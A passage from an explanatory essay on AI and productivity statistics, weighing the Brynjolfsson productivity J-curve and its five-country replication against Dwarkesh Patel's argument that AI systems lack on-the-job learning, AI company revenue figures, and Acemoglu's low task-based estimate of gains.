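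For computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues lacked comparable data on each firm's spending, so they took the multiplier from earlier work. In 2002 Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang had estimated that each dollar of computer capital was associated with roughly $12 of market value. Firms with many computers tend to have a great deal else that investors value and accountants don't record, so the estimate doesn't mean that buying a $1,000 computer makes a firm $12,000 more valuable. The standard error was about $4, which puts the 95% range at roughly $4 to $20. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a multiplier of 10 for their main calculations and also tried 5, 3 and 2.

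### The estimates for the United States

The table gives the results from the 2020 revision. The wording of the last row follows the article published in 2021, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the same 15.9% and attribute it to hardware and software.

| Recorded asset | Multiplier | True TFP level compared with official level |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | estimated for each year | 1.6% lower at the end of 2017 |
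| Computer hardware | 10 | 3.2% higher at the end of 2016 |
| Software | 10 | 12.4% higher at the start of 2017 |
| Hardware and software together | 10 | 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 |

A gap of 15.9% implies that American firms built trillions of dollars' worth of assets that never entered the national accounts. But the gap built up over decades, so the error in any one year's growth was much smaller. The adjusted TFP level was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it 13 years later, which implies that official figures understated TFP growth by only about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period.

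Most of the error comes from software. Firms began to increase software spending quickly in the 1990s, and at the end of that decade official figures understated TFP growth by up to about 1.25 percentage points a year. The error was close to zero in 2010 but had grown again to 0.3 points by the end of 2016. Hardware investment slowed after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, and by the end of the period the error from hardware was a slight overstatement of growth, as the model predicts for a technology that firms have largely finished installing.

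Software never reached that stage. More than twenty years after its curve began, measured TFP was still falling further behind true TFP because firms kept raising their spending. In the model, the upturn comes when investment slows, so it has no fixed schedule. Official figures can stay too low indefinitely while firms keep investing faster in a technology that keeps improving.

### Research and development: large hidden assets, almost no J-curve

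American firms have spent heavily on R&D for decades, and its multiplier is well above 1, so the hidden assets that go with it must be large. Yet correcting for them barely changes TFP. R&D investment has grown at about the same rate as capital for most of the period, so the hidden output and the hidden inputs nearly cancel. By the end of 2017, the correction lowered the level of TFP by 1.6% instead of raising it.

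R&D is therefore a real example of the formula's steady state. As it shows, large unrecorded investment is not enough to explain weak productivity growth. The investment must also be growing faster than the capital stock and be large enough relative to the economy to matter. Evidence that firms are spending a lot on retraining around AI does not establish either of these conditions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the AI-related error was still small in 2017, though growing.

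### The slowdown after 2004

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the J-curve could explain the American productivity slowdown after 2004, when firms were investing heavily in digital technology. They found that correcting for unrecorded investment makes the slowdown larger. The size of the effect differs between versions of their paper, which are easy to confuse because the figure of 15.9% appears in both with different dates.

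| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2018 draft | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Measured TFP growth, 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 1.63% |
| Measured TFP growth, 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| Measured slowdown | 1.23 points | 1.23 points |
| Adjusted TFP growth, 1995–2004 | 2.53% | 2.20% |
| Adjusted TFP growth, 2005–2017 | 0.85% | 0.71% |
| Adjusted slowdown | 1.68 points | 1.49 points |
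| Adjusted level above official, end of 2004 | 15.9% | 11.3% |
| Adjusted level above official, end of 2017 | 22% | 15.9% |

The correction raises growth in both periods, but more in the earlier one, when software investment was growing fastest. In the revision, it adds 0.57 percentage points a year before 2005 and 0.31 afterwards. It would have to add 1.8 points a year after 2004, almost six times as much, to eliminate the slowdown.

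The timing also fits poorly with the usual story about computers, in which firms invested in the 1970s and 1980s while productivity looked weak, then collected the benefits in the late 1990s. In the estimates, hidden investment becomes noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark about the missing computer age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this timing for hardware in their 2018 draft. Official figures also understated growth during the boom of the late 1990s. So this mismeasurement explains little of the original Solow paradox, and the boom was not an illusion created by earlier hidden investment. Firms may still have needed years to reorganise around computers, but showing that requires other evidence.

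In the one case that "The Productivity J-Curve" works out in detail, unrecorded investment explains none of the productivity slowdown, which is a serious problem for the popular version of the J-curve argument. The paper notes that this result depends on using the same multiplier, the amount of unrecorded investment that goes with each dollar of software, throughout. If the multiplier was higher after 2004 than before, the correction would be larger in the later period.

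### Whether the multiplier is constant

The multiplier probably isn't constant. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it separately for each year, the R&D multiplier varied substantially, and in the 2018 draft they describe the variation as consistent with share valuations in general. A multiplier that moves with the stock market can't measure only the training and reorganisation that go with a dollar of R&D, because firms don't double their training when share prices double.

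They allowed for this variation in R&D but had no yearly estimates for computers and software, which account for nearly all of the final correction. They therefore used a single figure, published in 2002, for the whole period up to 2017. A firm that installed its first central database in 1995 may have had to redesign every department, whereas one that replaced that database in 2015 perhaps only had to retrain a few people. If so, the multiplier fell over time, and the slowdown after 2004 was even larger. But the multiplier could also have risen, since later software affected more of how firms worked.

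The level of the multiplier is as uncertain as its path. The correction is roughly proportional to the multiplier minus 1, so the 12.4% correction for software would shrink to about 6% with a multiplier of 5 instead of 10, and to between 1% and 2% with a multiplier of 2. The 95% range of the 2002 estimate alone would allow a software correction of about 4% to 25%. The 15.9% figure is therefore best read as an illustration of what follows if the multiplier is near 10.

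The method also has trouble with subscriptions, because it attaches hidden assets to recorded ones and so works only if firms record some investment. A firm that rents its software by the month books the fee as a running cost and may record no asset, even if it reorganises completely around the service. Firms now rent much of their AI this way.

### Whether share prices measure hidden assets

The method also requires investors to value firms correctly on average. If they are too optimistic about firms that spend heavily on technology, the regression counts the excess value as hidden assets. Errors in individual share prices should roughly cancel across thousands of firms, but an error shared by a whole class of firms would remain in the estimate. Investors have made such errors about technology firms before, as in the dot-com boom.

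Market power is a harder problem, because it would bias the estimates even if investors made no mistakes. The model assumes perfect competition, in which a firm can earn no more than an ordinary return on its investments. A dominant software company can charge high prices for years, and investors rightly pay for those future profits. Its market value will then exceed its recorded assets by far more than it spent on training and reorganisation. The regression cannot separate the value of market power from the value of that unrecorded spending. If dominant firms also spend more on computers and R&D, as seems likely, the multipliers are too high.

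Even when the multiplier is correct, its excess over 1 includes both unrecorded assets and adjustment costs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat both as capital because a competitor who wanted the same installed systems would have to bear the same costs. That makes sense from an investor's point of view, but output lost to disruption is gone, and counting it as an asset overstates true productivity. The 15.9% figure does not show how much of it is disruption.

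Some errors bias the estimate downward. The regression can detect hidden assets only if they accompany recorded ones, so it misses those of a firm that reorganises successfully without buying anything. It also misses know-how that an entire industry or country shares, because no single firm's share price reflects it. The data cover only listed firms, which may do more or less hidden investment per recorded dollar than smaller businesses. For technology firms, the upward errors probably outweigh the downward ones, given how profitable the biggest of these firms are, but no one has measured the net effect.

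### The same method in five countries

Productivity growth slowed in most rich countries in the 2010s, so if hidden investment in digital technology explained the slowdown, it should appear in most of them. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed firms in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan, using data from 2006 to 2020. They estimated separate multipliers for R&D, software and organisational capital (the accumulated value of part of a firm's overhead spending), then calculated how far official figures understated TFP growth in each country.

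| Country | Software | Organisational capital | All three assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Understated by up to 1.4 points | Understated for most of the period | Understated by up to 1.6 points, in 2019 |
| Britain | Mostly under 0.4 points, overstated in recent years | Understated by up to 0.8 points, overstated after 2018 | Small understatement |
| Germany | Mostly under 0.4 points | Little effect | Small understatement |
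| France | Flat | Little effect | Small understatement |
| Japan | Flat | Little effect | Flat, apart from a small understatement in the early 2010s |

The American figures are peaks in single years, so they shouldn't be added to average growth rates, but they are still much larger than the earlier estimates. Bounfour and colleagues put the corresponding peak for software in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' work at 0.7 points in the years after 2006, half their own figure, even though both studies apply the same method to the United States. R&D again has little effect, at most 0.4 points in the United States and less elsewhere.

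The correction is too small to explain much of the slowdown outside the United States. It also widens the gap between American productivity growth and that of Europe or Japan, because it raises American growth most. Particular industries may still have J-curves. Bounfour and colleagues cite earlier work by Miyagawa, Tonogi and Ishikawa, who found at least two J-curves between the late 1990s and the 2010s in Japanese industries that use a lot of information technology.

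For some countries and assets, Bounfour and colleagues estimated a multiplier below 1, which would mean that investors value the asset at less than it cost. They regard such values as anomalies caused by the limits of their statistics or by inefficient markets. They kept a country's multiplier only if it was positive, statistically significant and above the price of the asset. Otherwise, they used the estimate for all five countries together.

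This rule makes it almost impossible to find that a country has no hidden assets. A value below 1 might be a statistical accident, but it might also mean that firms wasted money on software or that the software quickly became obsolete, and Bounfour and colleagues give no independent reason to rule these out. However, the replacement cannot have produced the main result. All the American multipliers were above 1 without it, and substituting higher values for the other countries should make them look more like the United States. Bounfour and colleagues also report that setting the low values to exactly 1 left their conclusions unchanged. Their account of software in France and Japan is harder to follow, since they attribute the flat curves there to multipliers below 1, which the rule should have replaced.

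The software data are a more basic weakness. Bounfour and colleagues had no figures for the software each firm owned, so they multiplied the firm's total assets by its industry's average ratio of software to total assets. To allow for subscriptions, they added a share of overhead costs, and they used a survey of Japanese firms to set that share for all five countries. Two firms of the same size in the same industry therefore get similar software estimates, even if one is fully automated and the other still uses paper. The multiplier for software partly reflects how investors value whole industries.

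Bounfour and colleagues explain the American result by noting that American firms develop much of the software the rest of the world uses. They also suggest that European and Japanese managers have been reluctant to reorganise. These two explanations have different consequences for the J-curve argument, because it concerns the firms that use a technology, not those that make it. If most of the hidden assets belong to the companies that make the software, the American error is weak evidence of how much users have invested. The error may also include the effect of market power at a few very large companies, whose share prices reflect profits from customers worldwide.

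They also see the faster American productivity growth since 2019 as consistent with their estimates. It is, but their curve for the United States was still falling near the end of their data, so the model alone did not predict that measured growth would pick up when it did.

### Evidence that does not depend on share prices

A more direct approach is to add up what firms spend on intangible assets, including those that national accounts leave out. According to figures that Bounfour and colleagues cite, France invests about 16% of its producers' output in intangibles, almost the same as the 16.3% in the United States, while Germany invests 10.7%. If high intangible investment were enough to create a J-curve, France should have one comparable to America's. Bounfour and colleagues reply that the direct figures miss assets that investors can see, and that countries differ in how well they record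 them. That may be right, but the direct data and the share prices still give different results for France, and we cannot tell from the study which is wrong.

Direct measures for Britain raise a similar difficulty. The Productivity Institute's *New issue of the International Productivity Monitor* summarises work by van Ark, de Vries and Erumban, who found that the stock of intangible capital grew somewhat more slowly after 2011 and contributed slightly less to productivity growth. If the growth of a stock slows while its assets wear out at a constant rate, investment must be growing more slowly than the stock. In the J-curve model, official figures tend to overstate productivity growth during this phase, so unrecorded investment would have made British growth in the 2010s look better than it was. But another article in the same issue, which covers only 2014–2019 and adjusts for errors in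 the prices of digital services, finds early signs of improvement.

The most promising data come from Belgium, where researchers can see what businesses buy from one another. In *Unveiling the J-curve*, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys used these transactions to measure each firm's investment in software, R&D, design, training and organisation. They report a firm-level J-curve, and returns on intangibles well above those on other inputs. Because their measure of investment is based on observed spending, a stock-market bubble cannot inflate it.

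Their data also show that the recording error arises because firms often book intangible spending as an intermediate input, the category for things they use up in production, such as electricity and packaging. Suppose a retailer pays a consultant €100,000 to redesign its warehouse. Statisticians calculate the retailer's output by subtracting its intermediate inputs from its sales, so the redesign lowers its measured output by €100,000 that year, although the new layout may last for a decade.

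The high returns that Bijnens and colleagues found could mean that each purchase comes with further unrecorded work inside the firm, as the J-curve argument holds. They could also mean that well-managed firms buy more training and design and would have done well anyway. Invoices are a good record of what a firm buys from others, but they would not include the process redesign done by the ten workers in the worked example.

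## The opposing case: AI systems still lack abilities that jobs require

The J-curve argument assumes that today's AI systems would raise productivity if firms reorganised around them. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on his podcast, thinks this overestimates the systems. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls the slow-adoption explanation "cope", a way to avoid admitting that the models can't do most of what workers do. He makes an exception for coding. Within a decade or two, however, he expects systems that could completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

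### The argument from hiring

Patel's case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms take on new people all the time, and most of them become useful within months.
2. An AI system with a skilled worker's abilities would be easier to take on than a person.
3. If such a system were for sale, firms would therefore buy its labour on a vast scale.
4. Firms are buying far less than that.
5. So today's AI systems lack abilities that skilled workers have.

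Patel argues that AI would be easier to take on than human workers because a system could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up whatever other copies of it had learned there. Hiring people is also risky, because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. A firm that had found one good AI worker could start another copy.

Patel also quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) to skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants. Byrnes says AGI will be able to do whatever lets these immigrants join an economy straight away. In *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) defines AGI as a bundle of chips, software and remotely operated robots that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as learning new skills or founding and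 running companies. In his view, AGI resembles labour more than capital in many respects. If he is right, electric motors and computers are poor precedents for how fast it would spread.

Byrnes is writing about a technology that he says doesn't exist yet. Patel argues that such a system would spread quickly, and infers from AI's slow spread that nobody has built one. Unlike Byrnes's argument, Patel's therefore depends on evidence about how much firms use AI now. Byrnes would also be wary of taking that evidence from GDP, which he thinks is a poor measure of technological revolutions. If a new technology is cheap and regulation keeps the rest of the economy expensive, GDP may hardly change.

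### Learning on the job

If the hiring argument is right, today's systems lack something that jobs require. Patel thinks it is mainly the ability to learn on the job, which AI researchers call continual learning. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model could easily learn it. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody would build a separate training programme for one small task in one laboratory. He says a new colleague would learn the task from a few corrections.

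Patel describes a similar experience of his own in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with Anthropic's chief executive that he published in February 2026. He says he has spent years building AI tools for tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. The models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, but he can't help them improve as he could an employee. He still hires people for this work.

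Patel also points out that AI companies pay other firms to build practice environments, where an AI model learns to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. He argues that this spending would be pointless if AI models were about to start learning such skills at work. He accepts that it makes sense to teach a common tool once instead of in every office. But he thinks most jobs depend heavily on company-specific knowledge, which general training cannot supply.

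Amodei gave Patel a different account of the training. He said Anthropic aims for enough variety that the model can generalise to tasks it has never practised, and doesn't try to cover every skill, just as earlier training on internet text didn't try to cover every sentence. He also doubted that continual learning is necessary, because a model can already take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and learn from them while it works. He compared that amount to days or weeks of human reading. He thought there was a good chance AI companies would solve continual learning within a year or two anyway, whereas Patel had written that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

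Coding is the best test of this disagreement, and each man cites it in support of his view. Amodei said that customers seldom complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding system, hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel replied that programmers are unusual because much of what a newcomer needs to know is already written down in the code. Amodei took this as a concession that reading can replace months of experience. It can if somebody has written the knowledge down, but the insurer whose claims rules exist only in its staff's memory would first have to record them. That work is the sort of complementary investment the J-curve argument describes.

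One reader of Patel's essay suggested that AI systems could also learn as a group. Tens of thousands of copies could collect examples at work, identify a skill they lacked, build practice tasks for it and retrain the shared model. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still master a new job sooner. This would work only for jobs that many copies can do at once and whose results they can compare, so a task specific to one laboratory would still be difficult.

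Patel's evidence about learning comes from the models of late 2025 and early 2026, and test scores have risen considerably since then. But METR's time horizons can't establish whether that evidence still applies, because a system could get much better at self-contained tasks without getting any better at learning one company's habits.

### Whether hiring is a fair comparison

Firms have had generations to adapt to employing people. A recruit gets a manager, a login and colleagues who know how to explain things to a newcomer. Before a firm can use an AI system, somebody may have to decide which databases it can read and who will answer for its mistakes. Hiring a person is easy partly because of this earlier investment, which a firm would have to repeat in some form for AI.

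For a large company to adopt Claude Code, Amodei said, its legal, security and compliance departments must approve the product, its leaders must justify spending perhaps $50 million on it, and managers further down must plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. A single developer can set it up easily, and start-ups adopt it many months before a large food distributor does. Amodei has a commercial reason to blame his customers' procedures rather than his product. But start-ups and large companies can buy the same system, so a missing ability can't easily explain why start-ups adopt it months earlier. The delay he describes is much shorter than the decades factories took to adopt electric motors.

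AI systems also cannot take legal responsibility for their work. A doctor can lose her licence and an auditor signs the accounts in his own name, so a firm that uses AI in these fields still needs a qualified person to be responsible for the result. This matters less in jobs without such rules, where the employer usually pays for an employee's mistakes anyway. Even there, managers know roughly what mistakes to expect from people, but another reader of Patel's essay observed that AI systems' errors are harder to predict, since the same system may fail at different points on different attempts. All copies of a system may also share a fault, which makes a large deployment riskier than hiring the same number of people.

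The comparison with immigrants has similar limits. Byrnes chose skilled and enterprising immigrants, who are the easiest to absorb, and even they may need a local licence to practise medicine or law. His example is stronger for immigrants who start businesses, because a new firm has no old procedures to change. If AI systems could found and run companies, they wouldn't have to wait for existing firms to reorganise, although they would still need customers and permits.

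Remote workers abroad are a closer comparison than either. For decades, American firms have been able to hire capable programmers and accountants in countries with much lower wages, yet they still employ many at home. Distance, language and a limited supply of experienced people explain part of this, and AI would have fewer of these problems. Even so, firms evidently don't replace their staff as soon as someone cheaper can do the work.

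*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes the most direct attack on Patel's view. It argues that the low cost of setting up AI is irrelevant if people don't know how to do it or can't be bothered to try. It then imagines that AI companies stop releasing new models. If missing abilities were the whole problem, the use of AI should level off soon afterwards, once firms had found everything the existing models could do. The commentary predicts instead that, with ten years to adapt, firms would automate most of the tasks in today's white-collar computer work. This prediction is untested, and it is about tasks, whereas Patel's argument is about whole jobs.

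### A tool and a substitute worker

An AI tool usually requires more reorganisation than a substitute worker, because it does only some of the tasks in a job. Someone has to divide the job between the tool and a person, pass information back and forth and check the results. A substitute worker does the whole job, including noticing when something has gone wrong and asking the right colleague about it.

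Suppose a claims handler at an insurer spends 60 minutes on each claim, and an AI tool can do the parts that take 40 of those minutes.

| Arrangement | Handler's remaining tasks | Supplying information and checking | Handler's total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 minutes | none | 60 minutes |
| AI tool, old process | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 45 minutes |
| AI tool, redesigned process | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | 28 minutes |
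| Full substitute | none | none | none |

Under the old process, the tool saves only a quarter of the handler's time, because she copies documents into it and checks every line it writes. If the insurer connects the tool to its databases and sends her only the doubtful cases, the saving rises to just over half. The insurer has to pay for that redesign before it benefits, so the J-curve argument fits this case well. A full substitute would save the whole hour under the old process, because it could take over her email account and caseload as they are.

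For a tool, then, missing abilities and slow reorganisation are largely compatible explanations. The handler has to check the work because the system makes mistakes it doesn't detect, and the insurer has to redesign the process because checking everything takes too long. Amodei defended the importance of slow adoption but also named a missing ability among the obstacles. He said models were not yet reliable enough at operating a computer, although their score on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months.

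Better models would therefore reduce how much redesign firms need, but they could also make earlier redesign worthless. The LessWrong commentary suggests that six months of patient coaching and note-taking could teach Claude Opus 4.6 most of a video editor's tasks, but adds that a newer model would be available by then. The notes would probably still be useful, but an elaborate system for catching one model's typical errors might not be. Hidden assets that firms scrap after a year can't raise measured productivity later. Firms that foresee this may put off the investment, which would look like slow adoption.

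The electric motor at the Taftville mill was close to a full substitute for an engine, but the large gains from electricity came decades later. A substitute worker might also bring its largest benefits only after firms had reorganised around labour they could copy at will. However, fuel was at most 3% of a factory's costs, whereas wages are about 70% of income in the growth-accounting example. Replacing workers at lower cost would therefore bring a large gain before any redesign, even if a J-curve followed. The J-curve may fit today's AI tools but not the first effects of a future substitute for workers.

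Patel's claim became narrower in the February interview. He accepted that adoption problems could cause a slight slowdown, and said he was arguing against people who claim that AI already has the abilities and only adoption is lacking. Amodei replied that he didn't believe AI was basically at AGI either. He said everyone in Washington would know if Anthropic had built what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Both therefore accept that no full substitute for human workers exists, but they disagree about how much AI tools can achieve without one. Amodei thinks existing methods could bring in trillions of dollars of revenue even if models never learn on the job as people do, while Patel doubts that AI can change the world greatly without that ability.

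### AI company revenue as evidence

Patel bases his claim that firms are buying little AI labour on AI companies' revenue. He writes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that this revenue is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) lower.

That factor of ten thousand is too large. In the February interview, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. These appear to be annualised figures, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* that OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion that year. The two companies together were therefore earning about $30 billion a year when Patel wrote. Ten thousand times that is $300 trillion, almost four times the $80 trillion that Byrnes gives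 as the size of the world economy.

Revenue has since grown quickly, but the later figures are less reliable. On 17 August 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, citing one unnamed source. In mid-August, the Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* that OpenAI had passed $40 billion. On 29 September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, from Axios, cited unnamed sources for a figure close to $70 billion. An increase of about 75% in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two OpenAI reports may use different definitions.

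The table compares these totals with a low reading of "tens of trillions" and with the $50 trillion Patel gave in the interview for all human wages, including those of people who don't work at a computer.

| | End of 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualised | over $20bn | over $40bn, or near $70bn |
| Anthropic, annualised | $9–10bn | over $65bn |
| Together | about $30bn | about $105–135bn |
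| $10 trillion of wages divided by revenue | about 330 | about 75–95 |
| $50 trillion of wages divided by revenue | about 1,700 | about 370–480 |

The gap was about three orders of magnitude when Patel wrote, and between two and three by September 2026. The correction doesn't overturn his conclusion, because if AI systems could do everything that knowledge workers do, firms would very likely spend more than one hundredth of those workers' wages on them.

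Wages are also the wrong benchmark for revenue, because competing AI companies would probably charge much less than a person costs. If they charged a tenth of the wage, replacing $50 trillion of human labour would bring in only $5 trillion. That is about 170 times AI revenue at the end of 2025 and 40 to 50 times AI revenue by September 2026. Patel writes that firms would spend "trillions" on real AGI, so he may have had a lower benchmark in mind, but that would make his factor of 10,000 even harder to explain.

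Limited computing capacity can also hold down revenue. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic must order capacity a year or two ahead and could go bankrupt if it expected tenfold growth and got fivefold. He therefore buys less than the company might need and accepts that it may be unable to serve every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that he is confident the technology will arrive soon but less certain when the revenue will follow. In the interview, he said the revenue would most likely take one or two years to follow but could take five. Patel suggested that such caution would make more sense for someone with more moderate expectations about AI progress.

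Revenue also does not rise in proportion to ability. Patel argues that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. If so, a system that matches the median worker would earn less than its test scores suggest, and revenue could jump once systems matched the best workers. This makes revenue a weaker guide to how soon such systems will arrive, since it might stay low until shortly before they do.

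The growth in 2026 is a bigger problem for Patel's argument than his arithmetic is. He expected AI companies to make significant progress on continual learning by 2030 and to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by then. If the press reports are roughly right, two companies together passed $100 billion in 2026, after growing 3.5 to 4.5 times in less than a year. One more doubling would take them past $200 billion. Either AI companies can earn a great deal without solving continual learning, or their models are getting better at it sooner than he expected.

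Fast growth also supports his view, because it suggests that firms can buy AI quickly when it does something they want. But spending reflects the gains customers hope for as well as those they have already made. A firm that pays for AI while still working out how to use it adds to Anthropic's revenue at once, but perhaps to its own output only years later, as the J-curve argument predicts.

Patel's reading of revenue also shares a weakness with the J-curve argument. He admits that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. When it didn't, he concluded that jobs require more than he had realised, and he expects to reach the same conclusion again in 2030. That conclusion may well be correct. But if someone attributes every disappointing figure to missing abilities, weak results can't prove them wrong, and the same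 is true of someone who attributes every such figure to delay.

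## A third view: slow or small gains are the true effect of AI

Some economists and computer scientists think the weak figures are roughly accurate. They accept that AI systems can do impressive work, and some expect the systems to get much better. But they think the economic gains are either small or spread over so many years that each year's gain is small. If they are right, official statistics are not missing a large gain, and there is no reason to expect a surge later.

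### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, one of the economists who found so little effect of computers in American manufacturing, produced the best-known low estimate. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which he first circulated in 2024, relies on a result known as Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 10% of the economy's costs and a new tool makes it 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources. So:

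TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the numbers Acemoglu used. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20% of GDP, and firms can profitably automate 23% of them within ten years, so the affected share is 4.6% of GDP. AI saves 27% of labour costs on these tasks, and labour is 53.5% of their total cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year.

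Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain about ten times as large as his. The table shows their result and how the estimate changes when Acemoglu's inputs change.

| Case | Share of tasks affected | Saving on total cost | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Share doubled | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Saving doubled | 4.6% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
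| Both doubled | 9.2% | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| Firms automate every exposed task | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 22.8% | 6.8% |

The fifth row is most relevant to the J-curve argument. If slow adoption were the only thing holding AI back and it disappeared overnight, the gain would be 2.9%, a little over four times Acemoglu's estimate but still modest for a decade. To reach 6.8%, Aghion and Bunel also assume that AI can affect three times as many tasks and saves more on each.

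Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements about each input produce a much larger one about the result. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues, including Anthropic's chief economist Peter McCrory, use a similar formula for three scenarios, in which TFP rises by 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% over only six years, to 2030. In the highest scenario, AI affects tasks worth half of GDP, firms use it for 60% of that work, and it more than doubles productivity wherever they use it.

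News reports give different figures for Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain from AI. His lower estimate, which allows for complex tasks that are hard to automate, is under 0.53% according to Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026). The 2024 draft gave 0.71% and 0.55%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and some reports still use 0.55%. He estimates a larger gain in GDP, 1 to 1.5% over the decade, because firms also invest more when productivity rises.

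### Whether newer systems have overtaken his inputs

The 20% figure is the most out of date. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces it to work by Eloundou and colleagues in 2023, well before any system had a METR time horizon of several hours. The 23% comes from work by Svanberg and colleagues in 2024. It depends on what is profitable, so better models raise it only if they also make automation cheaper or more reliable. The 27% comes from trials run by early 2024. Newer systems could save more, but workers still have to check their output.

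Acemoglu still estimates that AI will replace no more than about 5% of human work within ten years. He repeats the figure in a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He acknowledges that models have improved much faster than he and many others expected, but he sees few applications that firms can adopt easily and that change how they produce things. Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon* quotes him calling the 5% "no more than a guesstimate", and according to a summary by Inc. Russia, he thinks the forecast is holding so far.

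Under Acemoglu's formula, faster progress needn't change the estimated gain much. If the exposed share had doubled to 40% since 2023 and nothing else had changed, the ten-year gain would be 1.3%. Acemoglu told Fortune that really large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He doubts that this is near, so he partly agrees with Patel that today's systems lack abilities jobs require. In his example, an AI system that processes X-ray images does only one part of a technician's job, which also includes taking patients' histories, organising records and talking to colleagues.

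Acemoglu's essay uses speech recognition to illustrate the difficulty. He began using Dragon NaturallySpeaking in 1997, after an arm injury, when the program was already about 95% accurate. A recent version has a claimed accuracy of 99%, but users still have to proofread every message because one wrong word can change the meaning of a sentence. He also complains that consumers gained little from two decades of technical progress. The company that bought Dragon in 2000 went bankrupt within months, and later owners concentrated on hospitals and businesses. Such accidents of business history are weak evidence about how quickly AI will spread, but users would have had to proofread their messages under any owner.

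The most serious objection to the calculation is that it counts savings on tasks people already do but leaves out new products and faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but excludes the most important ways they could arise. Acemoglu agrees that new kinds of task would bring larger benefits, but he thinks AI companies are concentrating on automation instead.

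Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues estimated that AI had raised productivity at their firms by an average of 0.3% over three years, and they expected another 1.4% over the next three, according to Klement on Investing's *High hopes*. The first figure fits Acemoglu's forecast. If the second proves correct across the economy, the total would reach about 1.7% in six years, more than he expects for GDP in ten. Executives' expectations are weak evidence, but a measured gain of that size would count against his forecast.

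People who expect delayed gains would reply that his 27% cost saving is too low because it comes from trials in which workers got a new tool and little else changed. For the insurer's claims handler, redesigning the process more than doubled the saving. The criticism is fair, but doubling the saving raises the ten-year gain only to 1.3%, so their case also requires AI to affect many more tasks or bring benefits the formula doesn't count.

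### When one step holds up the rest

Acemoglu's formula adds up savings task by task. That works well for small savings, but the tasks that AI does not speed up limit the gain from very large ones. When a product needs several steps, the slowest one determines how much a firm can make, so speeding up the others achieves little.

Suppose a firm with ten employees sells reports. Each report takes one employee a day to write and another employee a day to check. AI then makes writing ten times as fast.

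| Arrangement | Writers | Checkers | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Writing ten times as fast, same staffing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Four writers retrained as checkers | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Writing instant, everyone checks | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first the firm gains nothing, because its writers can produce 50 reports a day but its checkers can still handle only five. Retraining four writers as checkers raises output by 80%, to nine reports a day. After that, even a system that wrote reports instantly would add only one more a day. Writing and checking took equal time at the start, so the firm can at most double its output unless checking also gets faster.

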